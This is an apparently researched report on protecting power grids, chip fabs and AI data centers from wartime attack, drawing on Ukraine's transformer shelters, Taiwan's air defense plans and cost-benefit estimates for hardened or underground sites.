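Two state bodies built the Level II shelters. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias per transformer, or about $2.9 million at 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The Restoration Agency, which manages public construction, paid an estimated 200 to 500 million. The parliamentary inquiry found Ukrenergo's prices broadly in line with the market and the agency's three to four times higher. Ukrenergo's figure is therefore a better guide to the engineering cost, though wages and materials differ between countries.

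Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told RBC-Ukraine that a shelter costs less than $3 million, about as much as one Patriot missile by his figures. A Patriot crew may need two or three missiles to stop one ballistic missile, and the shelter is still there after the first attack. But the comparison is incomplete, because a Level II shelter isn't designed to survive a ballistic missile, which a Patriot might stop.

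The shelters have a good record against drones. Shmyhal told parliament that almost all of them had withstood Shahed hits, some as many as 20, according to UNN. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, described a substation where Russia launched up to 20 Shaheds in a day and five or six hit. They damaged the outer net but not the concrete, he said in an account published by 112.ua. If both men meant the same substation, Shmyhal was counting launches as hits. Sukhomlyn also said that earlier drones carried only 40 to 50 kg, so a shelter that withstood them may not withstand the newer 90 kg warheads.

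Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs Ukraine's Energy Research Center, calculated that the protection around Ukraine's autotransformers was 98 percent effective (Media Center Ukraine, *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness*, 2025). By mid-October 2025, Russia had destroyed one of the 74 protected autotransformers, with a direct hit by a heavy missile. Some of the 74 may never have been attacked, so the percentage doesn't measure a shelter's chance of surviving a hit. The total of 74 matches the parliamentary inquiry's count only if it includes five transformers that crews were still connecting.

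Unlike a net alone, the concrete protects against blast and fragments. Ukraine is now adding shelters at smaller 110-kilovolt substations, where builders plan to put up the concrete first and the screen afterwards, according to Telegraf's *Є кілька кроків* (2026).

### Where the shelters fell short

Level III failed. The Restoration Agency signed 22 contracts worth a total of 98.3 billion hryvnias. They averaged about $106 million, roughly five times as much as the agency's average Level II contract. Foreign partners didn't want to finance such an expensive, untested design. By October 2025 none of the structures was finished, and work had been stalled for nearly a year. Sukhomlyn said they were 10 to 56 percent complete.

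Ukraine also lost transformers to delays at Level II. In the second half of 2024, missiles and drones destroyed several at sites where crews hadn't finished the shelters. Money was only part of the problem. The audit office found that the agency spent only 18.7 billion of the 35.9 billion hryvnias the government had earmarked for its program in 2023 and 2024. In the Kyiv region, builders completed none of the 26 planned shelters, and Focus asks in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) where 1.8 billion hryvnias for that program went.

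Shelters are also hard to build at a working substation. Crews have to switch off the equipment while they build around it, so Ukrenergo divided the work into stages, according to Ukrainian News' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed*. The owner of a new data center can avoid this by building the shelters before the substation goes into service. The shelters also have to let heat out, because a fully loaded 100-megavolt-ampere transformer gives off several hundred kilowatts and would soon overheat in a sealed concrete box.

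It is unclear how much of the grid has shelters. Nahorniak said in November 2026 that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers were inside concrete shelters. A month earlier, the energy ministry had reported that protection was finished at nearly 120 of 170 sites, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*. The two figures may cover different equipment. Nahorniak also said that Russia has stopped trying to break the concrete and now aims jet-powered Shaheds at transformers protected only by gabions.

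A sheltered transformer can also be unusable if the rest of the substation is damaged. Kharchenko said in Telegraf's *Зимой может не хватить оборудования для ремонта энергетики* (2026) that high-voltage substations cover 12 to 25 hectares and that Russian strikes also damage their relays, switches and supports. More drones then keep repair crews away. He estimated that a week of uninterrupted repair work could cut Kyiv's power restrictions to four hours at most.

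Ukrenergo has started covering the main control equipment as well as the transformers. Nahorniak said that three underground relay buildings had worked well, but that all 84 of the company's substations need one. Ukrenergo has also moved one whole substation underground and begun a second, each costing tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). A campus substation is much more compact than most of these sites, so it may be easier to cover its controls and switchgear along with the transformers.

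### Delivery times and shared spares

Buyers wait two to four years for large transformers, and the wait is hard to shorten because few factories make them. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, only two plants in the United States can make the large units needed for data centers important to defense.

An owner who loses a transformer can't restore power any sooner by ordering a gas turbine. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, had sold nearly all its production through 2028, so a new customer could expect to wait about four years. Smaller turbines derived from jet engines took roughly one and a half to three years to arrive.

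Purchasing also takes time. Kharchenko described a case in which Ukraine received money for grid equipment in March but still hadn't signed all the contracts seven or eight months later. Manufacturing takes another six to eight months. An owner can remove the contracting delay by agreeing on designs, prices and payment with a manufacturer in advance.

Sharing spare transformers reduces the number each owner has to buy. Suppose ten campuses each face a 10 percent chance per year of an attack that destroys three transformers. If each campus keeps its own three spares, they need thirty in total. If they share nine instead, and the attacks are independent, the spares will be too few only if four or more campuses are hit in the same year, which has about a 1.3 percent chance of happening in any given year.

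Wartime attacks are coordinated, so a transformer reserve large enough for storms and accidents may run out in weeks. Ukraine stocked up before this winter, but Kharchenko still warned of a real shortage by February or March 2027. The owners also need to agree beforehand on who gets the first transformer, or let the government decide.

Spare transformers have to fit more than one site, so members of a pool should design their substations with the same voltages and layouts. They should store the spares away from the campuses but near a railroad, since each weighs 100 tonnes or more. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security tested three transformers designed for quick replacement. Crews moved them from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week.

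American utilities share spare transformers through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, but the program requires members to sell them to one another only after a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency. A data center that owns its transformers would probably need a separate agreement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends a national reserve of important grid components. The research group Green Deal Ukraine recommends the same for the European Union and its members, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The group's report also found that 25 to 30 percent of jobs at critical infrastructure sites were unfilled, so a reserve needs trained crews as well as transformers.

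## Protecting chip fabs

A fab is harder to protect than a data center because it has to stay clean and still and needs constant supplies of power, water and gases. A company can copy a model to another site within hours, but not half-finished chips or the machines that make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI processors, is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). That is more than the $19 billion cost of the hypothetical 500 MW campus, including its chips.

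### Why short interruptions cost so much

Chips start as silicon wafers, discs 30 cm across that pass through more than a thousand steps over about three months. A hypothetical fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month would have about 75,000 in progress. If each sells for $20,000 when finished, those wafers would bring in up to $1.5 billion. A wafer may become worthless if the power fails while it is inside a machine, or if it waits too long between steps.

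The air in a fab's cleanest zones has at most 1,000 particles of 0.1 micrometers or larger per cubic meter. Lithography machines, which print the circuits with light, need a floor that vibrates at no more than about 3 micrometers per second, about a thirtieth of what a person can feel. Under SEMI F47, the industry standard for voltage dips, machines must keep working when the voltage falls to half its normal level for 0.2 seconds, but a deeper or longer dip may stop them.

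The table gives the companies' own figures for five accidents.

| Event | What happened | Reported loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About 6 exabytes of memory for Western Digital alone | About a month |
| Samsung, Texas, February 2021 | Shutdown during a grid emergency | 71,000 wafers affected, 300–400 billion won (about $270–360 million) | About six weeks |
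| Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | Fire over 600 square meters | About 17 billion yen ($155 million) of sales a month | Restart in four weeks, full output in three months |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | NT$3 billion ($92 million) | 70 percent of machines in 10 hours, all in three days |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) | Production resumed quickly, but some wafers were scrap |

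At the Japanese memory plant, recovery took more than 3,000 times as long as the power cut. Samsung had some warning before its Texas shutdown but still needed six weeks to recover, because crews had to restart and test each machine. The fire at Renesas burned about 5 percent of one cleanroom floor, but soot spread well beyond the burned area. Smoke is therefore at least as dangerous to a fab as to a data center cooled with outside air.

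TSMC recovered quickly from the 2024 earthquake because its buildings stayed standing and its most important machines survived. An attack could combine shaking, fire, smoke and a long power cut, so incidents like this indicate how sensitive fabs are but not how long a fab would take to recover from a missile strike.

Even a miss can interrupt production. Quarry engineers estimate ground vibration from an explosion in a drilled hole with

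v = 1,140 × (R / √W)^(−1.6)

where v is in millimeters per second, R is the distance in meters and W is the explosive weight in kilograms. For 50 kg at 1 km, v is about 0.4 millimeters per second, over a hundred times the lithography limit. An explosion in open air passes much less energy into the ground. If the vibration were ten times weaker, it would still exceed the limit for a moment and could spoil the wafers in the most sensitive machines, though it should not damage the machines themselves.

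### Underground fabs

No leading-edge fab is known to operate underground, and no large chipmaker has announced one. Engineers have published little about the idea, so the best evidence comes from laboratories and large caverns.

Burying a fab could reduce the vibration that reaches it from outside. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put two wings of its measurement laboratory in Maryland about 12 meters underground, partly because the ground there vibrates less and the temperature is steadier. But those rooms are far smaller than a fab, and a fab's own pumps and fans would still shake the floor.

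Size is a larger obstacle. A fab has a basement for pumps and pipes, a thick floor that damps vibration, the cleanroom, and a space above it for fans and filters. The hypothetical fab, with 50,000 square meters of cleanroom and a total height of 25 meters, would require excavating 1.25 million cubic meters. Norway's Gjøvik Olympic hall, one of the widest caverns built for people, is 61 meters wide, 91 long and 25 high, so the fab would need nine caverns of that size.

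Builders could instead use long caverns 20 meters wide, as they might for data halls. But overhead vehicles carry each wafer between machines hundreds of times, and a layout 2.5 km long would lengthen those trips and make it harder to reroute wafers when a machine breaks. Engineers would also have to bring lithography machines weighing 150 tonnes or more through the tunnels in pieces, and bring in new ones with each generation of chips.

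A fab also has to expel air that contains toxic or flammable gases and replace it with filtered outside air. If a buried fab exchanges 300 cubic meters of air per second and the air moves at 10 meters per second, it needs an intake shaft and an exhaust shaft, each with a cross-section of 30 square meters. Water can carry out most of the heat, as it can from a buried data center.

These problems look expensive but solvable for a small fab making essential military chips. For a leading-edge fab, burial would add years to a project that is already slow. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to begin mass production.

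### Strengthening the building and its utilities

Adding a heavy concrete roof to a working fab is even less practical than adding one to a data center, because cleanrooms have few columns to carry it. The owner of an existing fab can get more protection for the money by putting walls around the substation, pumps, water plant and gas stores. One of the most advanced lithography machines costs roughly $200 million, and a concrete transformer shelter like Ukraine's costs a tiny fraction of that.

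Fire walls are harder to fit into a fab than into a data center, because wafers have to move freely across the floor. Builders can divide the space above and below the cleanroom more easily, and fit smoke shutters to the air intakes. They can also store dangerous gases away from the main building, run each gas pipe inside a second pipe, and fit valves that close automatically when the ground shakes.

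The Renesas factory that later burned closed for about three months after the 2011 earthquake. Renesas then strengthened it, and when another large earthquake struck in March 2022, the factory returned to its earlier output in about a week. Stronger anchors and supports probably helped, though the shaking at the site was also weaker than in 2011.

Backup generators too small to keep a fab producing can still keep it clean. Suppose the hypothetical fab uses 150 MW, of which 20 MW runs its air filters, exhaust fans and safety systems. Diesel generators would burn about 970,000 liters a day to supply the whole fab, but only 130,000 liters, a little over four truckloads, to supply those systems. The owner would lose production during the outage but wouldn't have to clean the whole building afterwards.

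Fabs also need reserves of water and gases. Storing one day's water for a fab that uses 20,000 cubic meters a day would take eight Olympic pools, so recycling and a second source are more useful than tanks in a long outage. Gas supplies can fail far from the site. Focus Taiwan reported that, during the fighting in the Gulf, TSMC's finance chief said the company had several sources and sufficient stocks of materials such as helium and hydrogen, and expected little short-term effect.

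### Taiwan's air defense

Taiwan's fabs are within reach of China's short-range ballistic missiles. The simple flight-time formula gives about four minutes from launch to impact over 300 km. In October 2025, President Lai Ching-te announced T-Dome, also called the Taiwan Shield, a program to connect the island's radars and interceptors and add new ones.

Taiwan's present air defense uses Patriot missiles at high altitude, its own Sky Bow III and the Standard Missile 2 at medium altitude, and Sky Sword II, Stinger missiles and guns near the ground, according to yam News' *台灣防空戰力升級* (2026). On 26 November 2026 the air force put a new command system into service. It combines data from ground radars, early-warning aircraft and ships, so one unit can fire at a target another has found. This should save time and interceptors, since two batteries are less likely to fire at the same missile by mistake.

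T-Dome would add several parts:

- Another battalion of Patriot PAC-3 MSE missiles, new radars and an American command network called IBCS, according to Liberty Times' *強弓飛彈與銳二無人機均列「台灣之盾」* (2026).
- NASAMS, a medium-range system, and weapons against groups of drones.
- Strong Bow (Tien Kung IV), a Taiwanese interceptor that can reach an altitude of 70 km.
- A surveillance drone that can take over some of the work of damaged ground radars.

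The defense ministry puts Strong Bow in the same class as the American THAAD (Lo and Chin, *Report outlines missile defense plans*, 2026). Its stated task is narrower, which is to stop ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km. Deliveries should begin in 2028 and mostly finish around 2031, at a cost of about NT$36 billion ($1.1 billion), according to 蕃新聞's *強弓飛彈明年改列公開預算 2028年起陸續交付可攔1000公里彈道飛彈* (2026).

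Funding and deliveries are less certain than the design. In May the opposition-controlled parliament cut the government's NT$1.25 trillion special defense budget to NT$780 billion and left out weapons made in Taiwan (Chung and Chin 2026, *Cabinet mulls new special bill*). Lawmakers later passed a resolution calling on the government to fill a T-Dome funding gap of more than NT$400 billion ($12.6 billion) (Fang 2026, *Legislature okays NT$8.8bn arms fund*). The cabinet moved Strong Bow into a supplementary budget in September (ABC Color 2026, *Taiwán planea destinar 4.600 millones de dólares adicionales a Defensa en 2026*). In early November opposition lawmakers were still criticizing that budget, mainly over its drone purchases (聯合新聞網, *國防部追加559億購無人機艇 立委批離譜*).

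The American parts depend on Washington's approval, and an arms package worth about $14 billion was still stalled on 5 November, according to *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026). Approved weapons can also arrive late. 聯合新聞網's *我戰備急需肩射刺針飛彈…預算花去9成9 飛彈抵台數卻僅1成多* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Taiwan had received 63 of the 500 Stinger missiles due by the end of 2025, although the army and navy had spent almost all the money budgeted for them. The army expected the rest to ship in the last quarter of the year.

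Taiwan has not published a list of the sites its air defense batteries would defend first. In a March 2026 report, the defense ministry promised counter-drone systems for "important military facilities" and recommended nets, decoys, smoke and stronger shelters to keep command posts and key facilities working. Liberty Times' *美伊戰事啟示* (2026), which summarizes the report, doesn't mention fabs. Fabs may count as key facilities, but in a war they would compete for protection with air bases, radars, ports and power plants.

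Fabs may still benefit from air defense batteries placed to protect other sites. Taiwan covers about 36,000 square kilometers, so some fifty systems with a reach of 15 km could cover it in theory, compared with 24,000 for Russia. But those systems might not have enough interceptors for a large attack, and a single missile or drone that got through could contaminate a cleanroom.

### Fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany

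A fab abroad protects chip production the way a distant data center protects computing, but it takes years to build and may not make the same chips. Chipmakers give newer, more advanced processes lower numbers, so N2 is newer than N3 or N4. TSMC began making N2 chips in Taiwan in late 2025.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
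| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | Not confirmed for each fab | No public date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Older processes, 12–28 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Older processes, 12–28 nm | Planned for late 2027 |

The dates for the first three Arizona fabs come from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). According to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), crews should start moving equipment into the third fab in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that the company's $265 billion plan includes ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center.

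At the ceremony, President Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion and said the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometer chips. TSMC afterwards confirmed the $265 billion and has listed that process, A14, for the Arizona site without giving a date, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in 2028, but Taiwan's government wants the company's most advanced technology to stay on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026), so fabs abroad will probably remain at least a generation behind.

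Taiwan still has more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, according to a Finnish broadcaster cited in Central News Agency's *台灣護國「矽盾」成就* (2026). Across all manufacturing processes, TSMC has 86 percent of its capacity in Taiwan and Taiwanese chipmakers as a group have 83 percent, according to the Institute for Information Industry, a Taiwanese research body. The institute forecasts that the group will have 79 percent of its capacity in Taiwan in 2030, 5 percent in Japan, 3 percent in the United States and 1 percent in Germany (聯合新聞網's *資策會：半導體地位穩固 預估2030年境內產能占比79%* (2026)).

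These small shares understate what Arizona could contribute to AI, because its fabs make advanced chips. In April 2025 Wei said about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer processes would be in Arizona once a smaller version of the plan was complete, but he gave no completion date. The US commerce secretary wants 40 percent of leading-edge production in the United States before the administration leaves office in January 2029. Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice premier called it "impossible" to move 40 percent of the island's capacity there. Chips from Intel and Samsung could also count toward the US goal, but it is hard to reach because TSMC's first N2 fab in Arizona may not open until the end of the decade.

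If Taiwan's fabs stopped today, TSMC could still make N4 chips in Arizona, including some powerful AI processors. AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. But an AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to fast memory in one module, and most of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan. The company still has to build and equip its packaging plants in Arizona. Customers could turn to Intel or Samsung, but adapting a design to another company's process can take a year or more.

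### Stockpiles of finished chips

Finished chips are small and easy to store far from an enemy's missiles. The stock a buyer needs depends on how long production stops and how much supply continues from elsewhere:

months of stock = T × (1 − a)

The stockpile needed to cover an outage equals the length of the outage multiplied by the share of normal supply that is lost. If other fabs still provide 20 percent of normal supply, a three-month stop like the one at Renesas requires 2.4 months of stock. If a destroyed fab takes four years to replace, covering the gap requires more than 38 months of stock. Stockpiles therefore help most with accidents and limited damage.

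Stockpiles of AI chips are also expensive because the chips age quickly. Storing $13 billion of computing equipment for a year costs about $2.6 billion in lost value if the owner writes it off over five years, plus interest. The owner can instead run most of the equipment and reserve it for urgent work if new supplies stop. Spare parts are better to store, since they keep existing machines running. Old chips would hold their value much better after an attack, when nobody could buy new ones.

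### Whether an attacker needs the fabs

Many people in Taiwan believe that the fabs act as a "silicon shield", protecting the island because China and the rest of the world need their chips. An attacker that destroyed the fabs would lose their output, and the wider economic damage would make war more costly. Some opposition politicians object to TSMC's American expansion for this reason. Lawmaker Fu Kun-chi asked what would happen to Taiwan's security if TSMC became an American company, Michigan Public reported.

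Capturing the fabs would probably not give an invader their chips either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable, because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. Taipei Times (2023) also expected a war to stop supply, but noted that some commentators think TSMC's importance makes China want Taiwan more.

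The shield fails if the attacker mainly wants to deny chips to a rival. Suppose a rival gets 60 of every 100 advanced processors from a fab and the attacker gets 10. If the attacker destroys the fab, it loses 10 processors and the rival loses 60. The attacker has a reason to hold back if it cares about its own supply, but it gains from the strike if it cares more about the gap between them. American export controls strengthen the motive to deny chips to a rival, because they keep many of TSMC's best AI processors from Chinese buyers.

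Some of Taiwan's supporters have also discussed destroying its fabs to keep China from capturing them. Before his nomination as a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby repeatedly argued for doing so if China invaded, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs itself, which would make the island less attractive to invade. Yadav and Reason doubt that such a threat would be credible, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects it outright. The threat would also not deter an attacker who wanted the fabs destroyed.

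The silicon shield is therefore most convincing when China needs TSMC's chips and expects to keep receiving them. It weakens as China makes more of its own chips or loses access to Taiwan's. Fabs abroad may also weaken it, but they reduce what an attacker would gain by cutting off a rival's chips, because some of the rival's supply would survive.

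## What protection costs a commercial data center

Computing equipment makes up more than two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so a large percentage increase in the cost of the building, power and cooling raises the total by a much smaller percentage. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on the chance of an attack, the loss the protection would prevent and the income the owner gives up by opening later.

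### What a gigawatt costs

A 1 GW data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors costs up to $47 billion, according to Foxconn's chairman, cited in Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Its 3,557 racks would cost $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total, leaving $15 billion for everything else. Foxconn makes AI servers, so its chairman knows the prices but also benefits if customers accept them. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $8 million per rack, the racks would cost $28 billion. Epoch AI's total of $38 billion assumes the previous generation of Nvidia racks. Computing equipment makes up a little under 70 percent of both the Foxconn and Epoch AI totals.

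This example uses a hypothetical 1 GW campus, twice the size of the 500 MW one, to simplify the arithmetic. The campus costs $40 billion, with $28 billion for servers and network equipment ("chips" for short) and $12 billion for everything else. The table divides the $12 billion using percentages from the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The split is approximate because Bernstein's percentages are for an earlier generation of racks.

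| Part | Share of total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70% | $28 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.4 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $2.0 billion |
| Battery backup | 4% | $1.6 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.6 billion |
| Buildings, land, switchgear and other | 11% | $4.4 billion |

If protection adds 35 percent to the $12 billion, it costs $4.2 billion, or 10.5 percent of the cost of the whole campus. The percentage increase in yearly cost is smaller because buildings last much longer than servers. Epoch AI converts purchase prices to yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. That gives $6.7 billion a year for the chips and $1.6 billion for the rest. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion at Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Protection would add $0.55 billion a year, or about 6 percent.

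The increase is much larger for a company that rents space and power to tenants who bring their own servers. It pays only for the $12 billion part, so a 35 percent premium on that part raises its total investment by 35 percent.

### Why the published estimates differ

Published estimates range from 5 percent to 100 percent, but they are percentages of different things. The last column of the table applies each one to the invented campus.

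| Estimate | Source and interest | What the percentage applies to | Extra cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10% for shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections | Investment director at Kama Flow, a Russian investment company | Cost of the facility, probably without servers | $0.6–1.2 billion |
| 30–40% for an underground site | Consultant at iKS-Consulting, which studies the Russian data center market | A comparable surface site | $3.6–4.8 billion |
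| 100% for an underground bunker | Owner of an American company that sells bunkers | Price per square foot, without power, cooling or servers | $0.5–1.1 billion |

The lowest estimate comes from Roman Chustuzian of Kama Flow. He said that even if these measures add 5 to 10 percent, that doesn't compare with losing 87 percent of a facility's cost and months of operation, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*. He was arguing that protection is worthwhile, and "even if" suggests a rough upper limit rather than a builder's quote. He didn't explain the 87 percent. In the Russian wording on sia.ru, the increase applies to the cost of the facility, which probably excludes servers because his other cost figures do.

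CNews reports a separate forecast that data center service prices will rise by 5 to 10 percent on top of inflation and won't come down again. This increase in customers' bills can be close to the increase in building cost because many Russian operators rent out space for their tenants' servers. Operators also have a reason to blame price increases on protection, although electricity, scarce equipment and high interest rates are pushing prices up too.

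The 30 to 40 percent estimate for underground sites comes from Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting. CNews reports it along with the firm's average cost for surface sites, 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of IT load. That is about $15 million to $16 million at 80.54 rubles to the dollar, the rate Kommersant showed on 25 October. Burial would add $4.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt. The surface average is higher than the invented campus's $12 million per megawatt, partly because small sites can't spread fixed costs over as much computing.

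Other Russian estimates for surface sites start much lower:

- A 20 MW data center costs about 12 billion rubles without servers, or 0.6 billion per megawatt, Chustuzian told Kommersant in *Цели обработки данных* (2026).
- A campus of eleven data centers near Moscow may cost 0.6 to 0.8 billion per megawatt, according to ServerNews' *NK Group построит кампус из 11 ЦОД в Домодедово*.
- An 11 MW site needs 8 to 12 billion for construction and engineering, or about 0.7 to 1.1 billion per megawatt, according to a manager quoted in Vedomosti's *Облачный провайдер Cloud.ru введет в эксплуатацию первый ЦОД в 2027 году* (2026). He added that the servers can cost several times as much as the data center.
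- Rostelecom expects to pay about 1 billion per megawatt for a 100 MW site, including server equipment, according to ServerNews.

A premium of 30 to 40 percent adds between 180 million and 520 million rubles per megawatt, depending on which price for a surface data center is right. Buyers should therefore ask for the added cost as a sum of money as well as a percentage.

Patrikeev's percentage is plausible if most of the extra cost is for excavation. General building work accounts for about 15 percent of construction costs in Russia, while power, cooling and other engineering systems account for 75 percent, according to ServerNews. If only the building work became more expensive, its cost would have to triple to raise the total by 30 percent. Working underground also adds other costs, though the owner may save on cooling. But experts who spoke to Kommersant for *ЦОДы ищут бункер* (2026) also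 estimated 40 percent and said most of it would be running costs, which the owner would pay every year.

The highest percentage comes from Larry Hall, owner of the bunker company Survival Condo. He says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones 2026) that a new underground bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building on the surface. Hall has an interest in persuading customers that they need bunkers, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the price. A 1 GW computer with racks of 100 kW needs about 540,000 square feet of data hall, or perhaps twice that with room for equipment. At an extra $1,000 per square foot, burial adds $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Hall's 100 percent premium can add less than Patrikeev's 35 percent because it applies only to the shell.

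An existing bunker may cost even less. The cheapest one Hall's company has priced was $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot, less than his price for a new surface building. The buyer would still have to install power and cooling.

MeGa Plast, a developer in Omsk, makes much more optimistic projections. It plans an underground data center with 4,200 AI racks, combined with a 160-meter office tower, for 15.58 billion rubles ($193 million), according to CNews. It expects to reuse 100 MW of heat from the servers and recover its investment in 5.5 years. At iKS-Consulting's average cost, a surface data center for servers that give off 100 MW would cost about 125 billion rubles, eight times the Omsk budget for the data center and tower together. The company is still looking for major backers, and its figures are not a sound basis for other budgets.

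### Building time

Hall estimates that an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Experts in *ЦОДы ищут бункер* say a possible underground site in the Russian Arctic could begin trial operation in a year at the earliest. The area has no main communication lines, and few engineers want to work there.

Some customers may hesitate even after the site opens. The head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS told Kommersant that nobody certifies underground data centers, partly because power and network cables usually enter through a single shaft, where one accident can cut them all.

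Chustuzian estimates that rebuilding after an attack takes two to six months for engineering equipment, about a year and a half for a new building, and up to two years for supercomputers under sanctions. His equipment estimate cannot include large transformers, which take years to arrive. Even a damaged site that is still standing can stay closed for more than six months, as Amazon's in the Gulf did (Dalatey, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*).

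### When protection pays

An owner who wants to minimize expected losses should protect a site if

q × L > H + D

Here q is the chance of an attack over the site's life and L is the loss protection would prevent. H is the added cost of protection, and D is the profit lost because the site opens later.

If burial costs $4.2 billion and would save all $28 billion of chips on the invented campus, the owner breaks even without a delay when q is 4.2 / 28, or 15 percent. A year's delay that costs $5 billion in profit raises the break-even q to 9.2 / 28, or 33 percent. The delay then costs more than the burial itself, so an owner can gain more by speeding up construction than by negotiating a lower price. Ordering the chips late also keeps them from losing value in storage during construction.

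Over a site life of 20 years, a 15 percent chance of attack is about 0.8 percent a year, and a 33 percent chance is about 2 percent a year. Nobody can calculate the real chance, but the 2026 strikes give a rough idea. Russia has about 250 data centers, according to a Russian technology executive quoted in Kommersant's *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026), and Ukraine struck five of them, or 2 percent, in October. Companies have built or are developing about 230 in six Arab countries, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte in Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026), and Iran damaged three of Amazon's, or 1.3 percent of the total.

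These averages are misleading for a large AI campus. All five sites that Ukraine struck belong to three large companies, Yandex, Sberbank and VK, so the attacks were not spread evenly across Russia's 250 or so data centers. For a large site in a country at war with a capable enemy, q may be well above 2 percent. The owner has to multiply q by the chance that such a war starts.

L depends on the attack. If drones destroy ten of the campus's hundred data halls, the chips lost are worth $2.8 billion. Burial costs $4.2 billion, so it would not pay for itself by preventing the loss from one such attack, even if the attack were certain. Shelters, nets and duplicate connections cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. If they prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves when q was above 21 percent at the low end of that cost range, or 43 percent at the high end.

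Protecting shared equipment can pay for itself at much lower probabilities. The campus has about 18 large transformers, and concrete shelters at Ukrenergo's price of $2.9 million each would cost $52 million. If losing the transformers left the whole campus idle for a year, the chips would lose $5.6 billion in value over that year. The shelters would then break even at a q of about 1 percent. They stop drones but not heavy missiles. Construction would probably cost more in the United States, but even at five times the price, the break-even q would be under 5 percent.

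The owner should also compare protection with other uses of the money, such as building about 105 MW of spare capacity elsewhere for $4.2 billion. An owner who mainly fears losing data needs only a copy at a distant site.

### How quickly aging chips reduce the loss

The $28 billion is the value of the chips when the campus opens. If they lose value evenly over five years, protection saves less the later an attack comes.

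| Time of attack | Value of the chips | Break-even q, no delay | Break-even q, $5 billion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At opening | $28.0 billion | 15% | 33% |
| After 1 year | $22.4 billion | 19% | 41% |
| After 2 years | $16.8 billion | 25% | 55% |
| After 3 years | $11.2 billion | 38% | 82% |
| After 4 years | $5.6 billion | 75% | Never pays |

If an attack is equally likely at any time in the five years, the average value is $14 billion. The break-even q doubles, to 30 percent without delay and 66 percent with it.

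The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a 1 GW data center at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. If an attack comes at a random time in the first five years, the chips on the invented campus are worth an average of $8.4 billion with a three-year life and $18 billion with a seven-year life. Without a delay, the break-even q is 50 percent with the three-year life and 23 percent with the seven-year life.

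An owner who installs new chips every five years can use the same shelter for each generation, so L averages $14 billion for as long as the building lasts. A q of 30 percent requires a chance of only 1.8 percent a year if the shelter is useful for 20 years, compared with 6.9 percent a year if it is useful for five. This favors permanent structures, provided their power and cooling can handle later racks.

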